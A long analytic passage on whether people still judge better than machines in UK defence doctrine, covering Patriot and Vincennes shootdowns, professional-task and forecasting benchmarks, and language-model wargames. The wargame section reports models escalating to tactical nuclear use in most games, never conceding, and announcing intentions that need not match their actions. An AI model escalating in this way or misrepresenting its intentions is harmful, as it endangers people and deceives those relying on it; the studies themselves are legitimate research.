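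The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been the better judgement, but their training discouraged it.

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a person to decide before the system fired again, so they kept it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's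 seeker found the F-18 instead. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement, but Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted.

In 2004 an American general asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment, describing their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. He found that crews had learned rote drills, which made them brittle in the same way as the software. Bainbridge had already noted the irony of training operators to follow instructions and then relying on them to provide intelligence. Rules requiring human control did not help much because, in Hawley's experience, developers and users claimed to satisfy them with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

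The shootings are an imperfect test of the division of labour, because the RAF board listed several other contributory factors, including the routing of aircraft. It also found that a working IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado's loss. Hawley does not oppose automation, and thinks operators who intervene too much during a mass missile attack would be overwhelmed. But the Ministry concluded in 2018, from accidents with American air defences, that people guard against catastrophic errors by machines, which the crews of 2003 were in position to do but could not.

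The Army has since added oversight to engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software when events did not follow the script.

### The case for the list

Even defenders of the list accept much of this. De Winter and Hancock (2021), in *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary*, write that people are not naturally good at supervising automation. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of how designers have already divided work, not as a guide to engineering decisions, and judge it by six criteria from cognitive science:

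1. Plausibility: its assumptions are reasonable, because performance is the main reason for automating anything.
2. Explanatory adequacy: the statements do not contradict one another and rest on what psychologists knew about human limits.
3. Interpretability: engineers can understand it without equations.
4. Simplicity: no rival captures the pattern with less.
5. Descriptive adequacy: in aviation, robotics and driving, machines mostly gather data and carry out routine control, while people diagnose, plan and decide.
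6. Generalisability: it covers physical and mental work and, "more arguably", has stayed valid over time.

They also criticise the alternatives, because theories of complementarity do not help an engineer decide whether to automate a given function and are hard to test against data. The researcher Gavan Lintern has argued that people who abandon function allocation cannot expect engineers to take them seriously. This is a reasonable complaint about Dekker and Woods, because their question about how people and machines get along does not help anyone decide what to build.

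The six criteria explain why the list has lasted, but a theory can accurately describe what designers do even when the designers are making a mistake. The Army's use of Patriot fitted the list's description well. De Winter and Dodou were also writing in 2011, and they based their claim about generalisability partly on the fact that strong artificial intelligence had not arrived.

De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, asked whether people still believed the list's eleven statements. For each statement, respondents had to say whether humans surpass machines or machines surpass humans. The respondents were 249 engineering master's students, who used an electronic voting system, and 2,948 people in 103 countries, who answered through a crowdsourcing service.

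| Ability | 1951 list | 2015 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | People | Machines |
| Perceiving patterns | People | Machines |
| Long-term storage and recall | People | Machines |
| Improvising | People | No reversal reported |
| Reasoning inductively | People | No reversal reported |
| Exercising judgement | People | No reversal reported |
| Responding quickly and precisely | Machines | No reversal reported |
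| Repetitive, routine tasks | Machines | No reversal reported |
| Brief storage, then erasure | Machines | No reversal reported |
| Deductive reasoning and computing | Machines | No reversal reported |
| Doing many things at once | Machines | No reversal reported |

De Winter and Hancock add that the 1951 report had anticipated some of the apparent disagreements. The survey measured opinion rather than performance, and most respondents were judging machines in general. Still, the pattern matches the UK documents, in which sensing also moved from people to machines while improvising, judgement and inductive reasoning stayed with people.

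Only one recent experiment comes close to testing the list as a way of dividing a task. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people to remove simulated damage from a surface with a tool held by a robot arm. This required positioning the tool and pressing down on it, and pressing where no damage remained created new damage. Each participant worked under four arrangements: doing both jobs, positioning the tool while the robot pressed, pressing while the robot positioned it, and supervising while the robot did both. When supervising, participants pressed a button if the robot strayed, which the researchers had programmed it to do at fixed points.

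The researchers thought Fitts would recommend having the person position and the robot press, because this uses human dexterity and the machine's steady force. This arrangement caused less new damage than the reverse, took about as long, and left participants less frustrated. Participants also found it more useful and satisfying than working alone, but it was no faster and caused no less new damage. The robot doing both jobs was fastest and caused the least new damage, though participants then felt least useful and least engaged.

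Mol and colleagues take the results as support for Fitts, and the results do support using his list to choose between two splits. But the comparison rule, taken literally, would have given the robot the positioning as well, since it worked faster when it did everything. The results also give some support to the critics, because how well each side did its part alone did not predict how well the two parts would fit together. The robot positioned the tool well when it also did the pressing, but the pair did worse when a person pressed. Mol and colleagues suggest that people who had to follow the robot's path could only react to it. The study was short, the task was artificial, and 22 of the participants were men.

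### Designing for interdependence

Critics of the list have had to propose alternatives. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, who concluded that allocation means exploring a range of arrangements and the trade-offs between them. Coactive design, which the roboticist Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed for teams of people and robots, is the most detailed procedure for doing this.

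The designer breaks a joint activity into parts and asks, for each one, who could do it alone, who would need help, and who could make the result faster or more reliable by helping. The answers determine which displays, controls and communications the designer builds to support that help, so the designer thinks about the relationship between the parties before deciding who does what. Each side should be able to see what the other is doing (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability) and influence it (directability).

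The task of a British air-defence battery that has to identify an unknown aircraft shows the difference. Under the Fitts list, the computer tracks and classifies the aircraft, and the operator judges whether the classification makes sense. A coactive version might look like this:

| Part of the task | What the computer can do | What it needs from people | What the design has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
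| Define a hostile missile | Apply the criteria to every track at once | Staff who know which missiles the enemy has | A way to see and narrow the criteria in the field |
| Ask the aircraft to identify itself | Send the signal and read the reply | Aircrew who know that their equipment works | A cockpit warning for every fault, and a check after take-off |
| Explain a missing reply | Show which criteria the track meets and which codes are missing | A controller with the wider air picture | A working link, and a warning when there is none |
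| Fire or wait | Calculate how long waiting is safe | An operator who decides how to use the time | A display of the time left and of what each order will trigger |

After the Tornado's loss, the head of RAF Strike Command added the cockpit warning and the check after take-off to the Ministry of Defence board's recommendations. He wanted every aircraft to complete a positive challenge and response with a controlling authority. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault on the Tornado, though there is no firm evidence that its IFF replied to anyone during the mission. Under the new rule, the lack of a reported fault would no longer be taken as a sign that everything was working. These measures address interdependence without changing who decides to fire.

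Coactive design has weaknesses too. Designers have to foresee how people and machines will affect each other, and Hollnagel and Dekker argue that work as designers imagine it always differs from work as people do it. A better link to a controller also helps little if the operator has only a minute. And designers still have to start by assessing what each party can do and how reliably, so they need the kind of information that the Fitts list was meant to supply.

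### What the objections refute

The objections are strongest against the method. A designer who looks only at who performs each task better cannot know whether the operator can still do the remaining tasks. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule, although it holds for tasks like the battery's log, which teach the operator little that the rest of the job requires. The Ministry's own remedy for disengaged operators is to keep them searching, which is closer to Bainbridge's view than to the Ministry's comparison of strengths.

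The criticisms leave most of the list's content intact, and Jordan accepted it from the start. Whether machines have overtaken people at a particular ability is a factual question that arguments about how to divide work cannot settle. Dekker and Woods weaken the content in one respect, by denying that the strengths are fixed. The 1951 psychologists explained judgement as the recall of similar cases, and the Patriot crew in Kuwait had hardly any to recall. A person with years of practice on real traffic may judge an ambiguous contact better than a machine, while someone who has only done a short course of drills may not.

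## What judgement means and how well machines now do it

The claim in premise 2 that people judge better than machines can't be checked without defining good judgement, which depends on how the word "judgement" is used. The UK documents use it for at least four activities.

Assessing an ambiguous situation means working out what is happening when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. There is a correct answer, even if nobody learns it in time. The Patriot crew in Kuwait wrongly assessed the Tornado as a missile.

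Forecasting means estimating how likely something is to happen. A single forecast is hard to assess, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. A long run of forecasts is easier to assess, because if someone gives a hundred different events a 70% chance, about seventy of them should happen.

Weighing values means deciding how much one good or harm counts against another, such as the safety of soldiers against that of villagers. People who agree on every fact and forecast can still disagree about this.

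Making an authorised decision means using the power to commit an organisation to a course of action, and answering for the result. The decision is valid because of who made it, so a magistrate's verdict binds the defendant even if a law student in the public gallery followed the evidence better.

### One strike and the four senses

Suppose a British commander is watching drone video. Four men are carrying long crates into a farmhouse on the edge of a village, two miles from a base that came under rocket fire the night before. The commander can strike the house now, wait, or send a patrol.

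| Sense of judgement | What the commander has to settle | How anyone could tell whether the commander did it well |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the situation | Do the crates hold rockets, and are the men fighters? | Search the house afterwards |
| Forecasting | How likely is an attack tonight if the force waits? How many villagers would a strike kill? | Compare many such estimates with what happened |
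| Weighing values | How much danger to villagers is acceptable in order to protect the soldiers at the base? | No measurement settles it, though people can argue about the reasons |
| Making an authorised decision | Should the order go out? | Check that the commander had the authority and followed the law |

The answers affect each other. If a better estimate shows that the villagers will have left by dusk, the commander no longer has to weigh their lives against those of the soldiers, although nobody's values have changed. The law of armed conflict also combines the senses of judgement. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The attacker has to forecast the harm and the advantage, but whether the harm is excessive depends on values.

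A researcher can compare a person with a machine only where an independent standard exists. There is one for identifying rocket crates, where one analyst may be more accurate than another and a machine may be more accurate than both. There is no agreed way to score how someone weighs the safety of soldiers against that of villagers. Some philosophers think such questions have correct answers, but they disagree about what the answers are, so they cannot supply a standard. Authority is not a skill, so a captain who gets better at analysing targets still cannot approve strikes that require a colonel's approval.

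Premise 2 is therefore a claim about skill only when judgement means assessment or forecasting. People may have good reasons to keep values and authority under human control, but superior human skill is not one of them.

### How the UK documents use the word

The UK Ministry of Defence used "judgement" to mean assessment when it explained in 2018 why people understand context better than machines (paragraphs 4.6 and 4.7). Its example is a soldier who must tell a combatant from an armed child. Once he knows which he is facing, he still has to decide whether to shoot.

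In paragraph 4.8, which concerns values, the Ministry says that commanders will have to balance the reasons for deploying people against the moral and legal reasons for keeping them out of danger. It expects this to be complex in some cases but does not claim that people do it better than machines. Paragraph 4.9 makes risk a human responsibility, in a sentence that first discusses assessment and then authority.

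The Ministry does not argue that people should be responsible for risk because they understand context better, though a reader could easily conclude this from reading these paragraphs in order. If a machine became better at assessing risk, the reason given in paragraph 4.6 would no longer hold. The rule in paragraph 4.9 would still stand, but without a stated reason.

The later documents have the same problem. The 2024 information note takes the word "judgement" from the 1951 list, where it meant a way of assessing a situation. The 2025 concept separates judgement from ethics and accountability but does not define it, so a planner could read it as either a skill or a right to decide.

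### Tests of professional assessment

Much of the recent evidence on assessment comes from civilian office work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, finance and engineering. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work, such as a legal document or a spreadsheet. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

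For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the human's work with the models' without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons.

The scores rose quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores count ties as well as wins, so graders preferred the human's work to GPT-5.5's in only about 15% of comparisons, but the scores do not show how often GPT-5.5's work was better. OpenAI also runs the test and sells some of the models.

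GDPval measures assessment only as part of a larger job. A lawyer preparing a memo, for example, has to work out what the problem is, write clearly and lay out the page. In 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, including formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. A model could therefore improve its score without getting better at working out what is going on. The graders may also have recognised some models by their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts who compared the same pair of results agreed only 71% of the time, so the standard is uncertain even for ordinary professional work.

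Other experts rated how serious GPT-5's failures were. Most often they found the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They judged about 29% of the failures to be bad or catastrophic, and about 3% to be catastrophic. Catastrophic failures included wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. In a headquarters, these could matter more than all the others. But Patwardhan and colleagues did not ask the experts to rate the human failures too, so the figures do not show whether professionals make such mistakes less often.

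The experiment most relevant to premise 2 tested how a model copes with missing context. The normal GDPval request gives the model all the context it needs. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote shorter versions, on average 42% as long, that left out details such as where to find particular data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these and had particular trouble working out the context. This fits the Ministry's view that machines struggle with ambiguity, but the experiment covered one model from 2025, and the researchers did not report how well professionals would have done with the same shortened requests.

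Later models may cope better. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, claims that the model uses context to fill routine gaps in its instructions and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. This is the developer's own claim, and it compares Astra with earlier models, not with people.

Some newer tests compare models with people directly. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a trial in which the company Mercor paid 12 licensed junior accountants to complete simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. They averaged about 37%, and individual attempts ranged from 0% to about 90%. Most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in less than ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the average accountant.

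The result is striking, but the study was small, had only four tasks and used junior staff. Barton also describes the tasks as medium-length and well-defined. The result therefore supports the Ministry's rule of thumb about codified work, which already covered accounting in 2018, but provides much less evidence for its claim that people handle ambiguity better.

Longer and less tidy jobs are harder for machines. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and the data company Scale AI run a test called the Remote Labor Index. It uses 240 paid jobs that freelancers had completed through the platform Upwork, taking 29 hours on average. Professionals check whether the AI's work is as good as the freelancer's. A Dutch news article, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), reports that the best system matched the freelancers on 2.5% of the jobs in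 October 2025 and on 41.3% in November 2026. The best system in November was Claude Fable 5.2, and the next best model reached 21.3%.

AI did worst on jobs with many files that have to fit together, such as the drawings and 3D model of a house. A headquarters has similar problems when its movement timetable, fuel estimate and artillery plan all depend on each other. The test also leaves out conversations with the client, which is often how a freelancer learns what the job really is.

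A benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026 produced an even lower score. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% on difficult professional tasks in 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design. *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, menow.fr's French consumer guide to the results, names the model as Claude Opus 5.5 and gives GPT-6 Astra 9.6%. These scores show that the tasks are hard for models, but they do not compare models with professionals, and a human expert in one field might also do badly in the other ten.

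Medicine would be a good test of how well machines make assessments, because a doctor, like an intelligence analyst, infers an unseen cause from incomplete signs. However, published results often lack the doctors' scores needed for a comparison. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, a health benchmark, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5%. The table gives no scores for doctors, so it doesn't show whether either model is better than a clinician.

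Professionals, then, no longer generally produce better work than machines on desk tasks that someone has already defined. Their advantage has lasted longer where the job is long, its parts have to agree, or the worker has to find out what is wanted. The commander in the example faces a problem of the latter kind, because nobody has already gathered everything relevant to the four men and their crates.

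### Tests of forecasting

Forecasting is easier to mark, because the outcomes eventually become known. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time. Over many questions, forecasters who are confident and right score well, but confident mistakes worsen a score sharply. A model also cannot have memorised the answers, since nobody knows them when the forecasts are due.

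Professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models in early 2026 on FutureEval, a benchmark launched in February by Metaculus (2026), which runs a public forecasting platform. The benchmark gives the main models a standard prompt and compares their forecasts with those of the platform's users and a group of professionals. Metaculus projected that models could pass its users by April 2026 and the professionals by the middle of 2027.

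Some AI systems caught up sooner on other tests. In July the Forecasting Research Institute published an analysis of ForecastBench, its continually updated set of forecasting questions. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the analysis suggested that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Most operators and planners are not superforecasters, so a machine that matches superforecasters probably forecasts better than the staff of a typical headquarters.

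On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants had predicted, for example, whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

Three AIs finishing in the top five is better evidence of the machines' skill than the win, because the winner among hundreds of entrants is usually lucky as well as good. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a Telling the Future essay by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, likens such results to exhibition matches because the tournaments are not strict head-to-head tests. It adds that the best human forecasters already use AI to find information. The people in the Cup therefore probably had help from AI, which makes the machines' results more impressive but leaves open how well either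 side would do alone.

The Cup does not show that Metaculus's projection was wrong, because FutureEval tests the main models on a standard prompt, while the Cup's strongest entrants are specialised systems. Some combine models from different companies, which investigate parts of a question and then debate the answer. The British company Mantic also gives its system paywalled datasets. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialised systems.

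The Ministry attributed people's advantage with new problems to their ability to approximate, so the reason machines forecast well matters for premise 2. Telling the Future suggests that human forecasters often use judgement because proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's electoral board, which let it base nearly every part of the forecast on how often similar things had happened before. On this account, people can approximate, but a machine with enough records and time does not need to.

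The forecaster still thinks that AI has worse judgement than people, because it hasn't learned from experience how things tend to go, as people have. AI systems sometimes apply probability wrongly, are too confident in their reasoning, or miss connections that other forecasters make. People make these mistakes too. The larger problem for a military user is that the method depends on records. Elections happen regularly and governments publish the results, but there may be no useful record of how often a particular militia has attacked after moving crates into a farmhouse.

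The commander's questions are also conditional, unlike most tournament questions. A tournament might ask whether the militia will attack the base this week, but the commander needs to know how likely an attack is if the force strikes the house and how likely it is if the force waits. Astral Codex Ten reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to the writer thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average intelligent person.

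A commander deciding whether to strike needs to know what difference the strike would make, and even a good conditional forecast may not show this. Past records might show that attacks were more common in the week after a strike than in a week without one. This could mean that strikes provoke attacks, or only that commanders order strikes where the enemy is already active. In a real war, nobody can check an estimate of the strike's effect afterwards, because no one sees what would have happened if the force had chosen differently.

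Governments have nonetheless started to buy these forecasts. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Mantic has worked for the British government, though the article does not mention defence. If the forecasts are as accurate on the government's questions as they were in the tournament, it will be hard for the UK to maintain that people handle uncertainty better than machines, at least where forecasts can be scored.

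### Wargames with language models

No enemy tries to make the machine fail in the professional tests or the forecasting tournaments. An intelligence analyst has to consider that the men may have carried empty crates into the farmhouse in full view of the drone to mislead whoever was watching. Wargames come closer to testing military judgement because players have to choose while an opponent is also choosing. But wargames usually have no correct answers to score against, so it is much harder to say who played well.

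*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, is one of the best-known early studies. It compared national-security experts with language models in a game about a crisis between the United States and China, with two moves and 21 possible actions. The people and the simulated players agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the models were, and how many actions they chose, depended on the model and on how the researchers used it, such as whether they asked it to write out a discussion between the players or to state the team's actions directly. The simulated discussions had little real exchange between the players, and the simulations could not reflect the players' backgrounds or personal preferences.

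In the same year, Rivera and colleagues tested several language models in simplified conflict scenarios and found that they tended to escalate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes that result as a reason to worry that AI advisers might recommend aggression. Developers have since released several generations of models, so these studies no longer show what current models can do.

Payne, who works at King's College London, ran a much longer game. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a tournament of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios ranged from a test of an alliance to a threat to a regime's survival. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, and announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The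 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, a rule occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

The table gives the percentage of games in which each model reached each stage.

| Model | Nuclear threats or posturing | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
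| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14%, in both cases through the accident rule |

Only Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting position, which they did in 6.9% of choices.

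The models' behaviour also changed a great deal with the scenario. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games and won none. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters. Payne warns that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

Some of this performance can be checked by comparing a model's forecast of its opponent's next action with what the opponent did. In the games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were wrong by an average of 85 points on a scale with all-out nuclear war at 1,000, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. The forecasts were least accurate when a normally restrained opponent escalated near a deadline. A researcher could give human players the same forecasting test, but only models played in Payne's tournament.

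### What a difference from human choices shows

The remaining choices, such as whether to use a nuclear weapon to avoid losing territory, have no agreed right answer. When a model and a group of experts disagree about them, that alone does not show which is wrong. Agreement would not prove that the model was skilled either, because a model that imitated the experts perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

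Experts also disagree with each other. If two teams of officials differed on half of the actions in the US–China game, a model that differed from both to the same degree would not be unusual. The comparison needs a measure of how much human teams normally differ, just as GDPval's 71% agreement between graders helps readers interpret its results.

Payne finds that his models used nuclear weapons remarkably often compared with history. No state has used one in war since 1945, but leaders in real crises knew that millions of people could die, while the models were playing a game in which nobody died and every match had a winner. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier for models to learn than surrender, or that the models treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation. The game's design may also have contributed, since a player who gives ground comes closer to losing.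 Human officials playing the same scenarios would be a much better comparison than history.

A difference may also reflect values instead of skill. Suppose a model and a general agree on the chance that a nuclear strike would win a war and on how many people it would kill, but only the model recommends the strike. The model has given the deaths less weight, or has given them none while producing text that resembles strategic reasoning. A government would have a strong reason not to let such a model decide, even if the general were no better at assessment or forecasting.

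Payne argues that AI simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. This makes sense for predicting what human leaders will do. Human behaviour is a weaker guide to the best choice, because leaders can misread each other and drift into conflict, as the political scientist Robert Jervis describes in one of the theories that Payne tests.

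Researchers can still test consistency without knowing the right answer. In the US–China game, the simulated players became more or less aggressive depending on whether the researchers asked for a discussion or a list of actions. The crisis was the same in both cases, so the change had no military reason, and a commander who received both recommendations could not rely on either. GPT-5.2's change under a deadline is different, because a leader who is about to run out of time may have good reason to take greater risks. The wording of a question can also change people's choices, so a fair test would give the human experts the reworded crisis too.

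## Reading context and unfamiliar situations

The boldest claim in the Ministry's 2018 note is that people understand context better than machines, and that machines tend to fail when a problem differs wildly from the data behind them. Tests of professional work can't settle this, because whoever sets the task has usually collected the relevant material already. It is also hard to compare people and machines at "context" as a whole, since the word covers at least four things:

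1. Having the information: knowing the facts about this place at this moment, such as who went into a house an hour ago.
2. Background knowledge: knowing how things usually go, such as when farmers in the area start work.
3. Noticing that the situation is not the expected kind: realising that the usual assumptions no longer apply.
4. Seeing through deception: working out that someone has arranged the evidence to mislead.

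A person or a machine can have current information about a place without understanding it, or the reverse. A soldier on his first day in a village may see an event clearly but not understand it, while a scholar who has studied the village for years may not know what happened there that morning.

### The child with the gun

In the Ministry's example, a soldier who has to tell a combatant from a child with a gun needs all four parts of context. A machine is more likely to read some of these parts correctly than others.

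| Part of context | What the soldier needs to know | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The figure's height, face and grip on the gun, and who was in the house before the assault | A camera in the room, and ideally film of the house from earlier in the day |
| Background knowledge | How frightened children behave, and whether local armed groups recruit them | General knowledge, plus a record of anything the neighbours told the last patrol |
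| Noticing the unexpected | That someone holding a gun here may not be a fighter | Categories that allow for this, since software that sorts people only into armed and unarmed will report an armed person |
| Seeing through deception | Whether someone sent the child in to draw him into the open | A reason to ask why the child is there |

Much of the soldier's advantage comes from being in the room. He can get more information by shouting a warning, stepping back behind the wall or looking again. A robot with a good camera could do the same, and might be able to wait longer, because nobody dies if the child shoots the robot. Getting the robot through the door depends on how well it can move rather than how well it understands the situation.

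The UK Ministry of Defence also expected machines to be good at some of this. According to paragraph 3.17 of the same note, a force that places its sensors early can observe "patterns of life", the daily routine of a place, and so gain better "contextual information" for spotting anomalies. A machine that had watched the house for a week might know that a family with a ten-year-old lived there, which the soldier, who had arrived by helicopter that night, might not.

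The Ministry's two possibilities can also both be true, because some armed groups use children as fighters. If the figure is both a child and a fighter, the soldier cannot work out from context alone how much danger to accept before he shoots.

### Iran Air Flight 655

People can also misread context when the right data are in front of them. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, with about 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and recorded its measurements. The official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), could therefore compare the crew's reports with the data second by second.

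The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointing at the boats. The turn threw books and equipment around the room where the crew followed the battle. The airliner took off 27 minutes late, from an airfield that Iran's military also used, and flew towards the ship. The missiles hit it about seven minutes after takeoff. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

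The crew's first mistake was to identify the airliner as an F-14 fighter. The identification operator saw a brief reply to the ship's identification signal, using a code that intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The airliner itself sent only a civilian code. Fogarty thought the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. After the operator selected the airliner on his screen, his equipment kept sending signals to the area where it had been at that moment, and the weather carried signals unusually far. The equipment therefore contributed to his error, although Aegis never attached the military code to the airliner.

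The other mistake was an operator's repeated report, in the last minute, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. It had climbed steadily since take-off and was at about 12,950 feet when the first missile left the launcher. The operator's console would have shown this. The officer who advised the captain on air threats also had the height on a console directly in front of him, but he passed on the reports without checking. Several of the crew later remembered a height of about 7,800 feet. Fogarty concluded that one of them had seen that figure after the missiles struck, as the aircraft fell.

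Drawing on advice from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, Fogarty suggested that the operator had become convinced of an attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, which the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment". He also thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone.

The crew had accurate background knowledge, but it wrongly suggested that the aircraft was military. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, Iranian fighters had flown during a battle with American ships in April, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But these figures count only aircraft that a ship had thought suspicious enough to challenge, while more than a thousand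 commercial flights crossed the area in a week. A crew that judged the odds from past challenges would have greatly underestimated the chance that the aircraft was an airliner.

Most of the crew failed to notice that the aircraft did not fit their expectations. One officer saw it slowly climbing, jumped up and said that it might be a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the crew went on treating it as an F-14.

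The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged that the same aircraft was no threat. He considered its course relative to his ship, F-14s' limited ability to attack ships, the absence of any fighter's radar signal, and past experience. Some of his crew thought it was a regular passenger flight. Human judgement was better on the Sides than on the other ship, but the Sides was not manoeuvring in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading straight for it, so circumstances could explain the difference as much as skill.

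The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, thought the false report that the aircraft was descending might have been "pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the crew would probably have fired even if they had read every number correctly, because an unidentified aircraft was closing on the ship without answering warnings and could still have attacked from 13,000 feet.

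Crowe also pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and called this "still a matter for human judgment". Aegis had the right height, speed and civilian code but did not interpret them. The case therefore shows that a person's reading of context can be less reliable than the data it is based on, but not that a machine would have understood the situation better. Software that compared the spoken reports with the radar track could have caught the false reports that the aircraft was descending. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider two simpler changes, adding height to the large screens the captain used and making the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft.

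### Unfamiliar puzzles

The Ministry's claim about new problems is easier to test. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 measures how well AI systems handle games they have never seen. Each game is a small, abstract, turn-based world with no explanation of its rules or aim. The player has to experiment to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games, and the human tests involved about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for skill at puzzles.

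A model that had seen the games during training could remember the answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on earlier versions of the test, explains that to reduce this risk, the foundation takes record scores only from private or semi-private tasks. The main ARC-AGI-3 scores also come from a semi-private set.

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up. The score depends on both whether the player finished and how many actions it needed, so it does not mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the games. François Chollet, who devised the original ARC test, gave the figure as 66% in a post, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the published table as the primary record.

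Astra also scored 99.9% with a different "harness", the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condense long conversations.

Comparing the 99.9% with March's 0.50% would therefore mix improvement in the models with improvement in the set-up, which can make a large difference on its own. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense the conversation.

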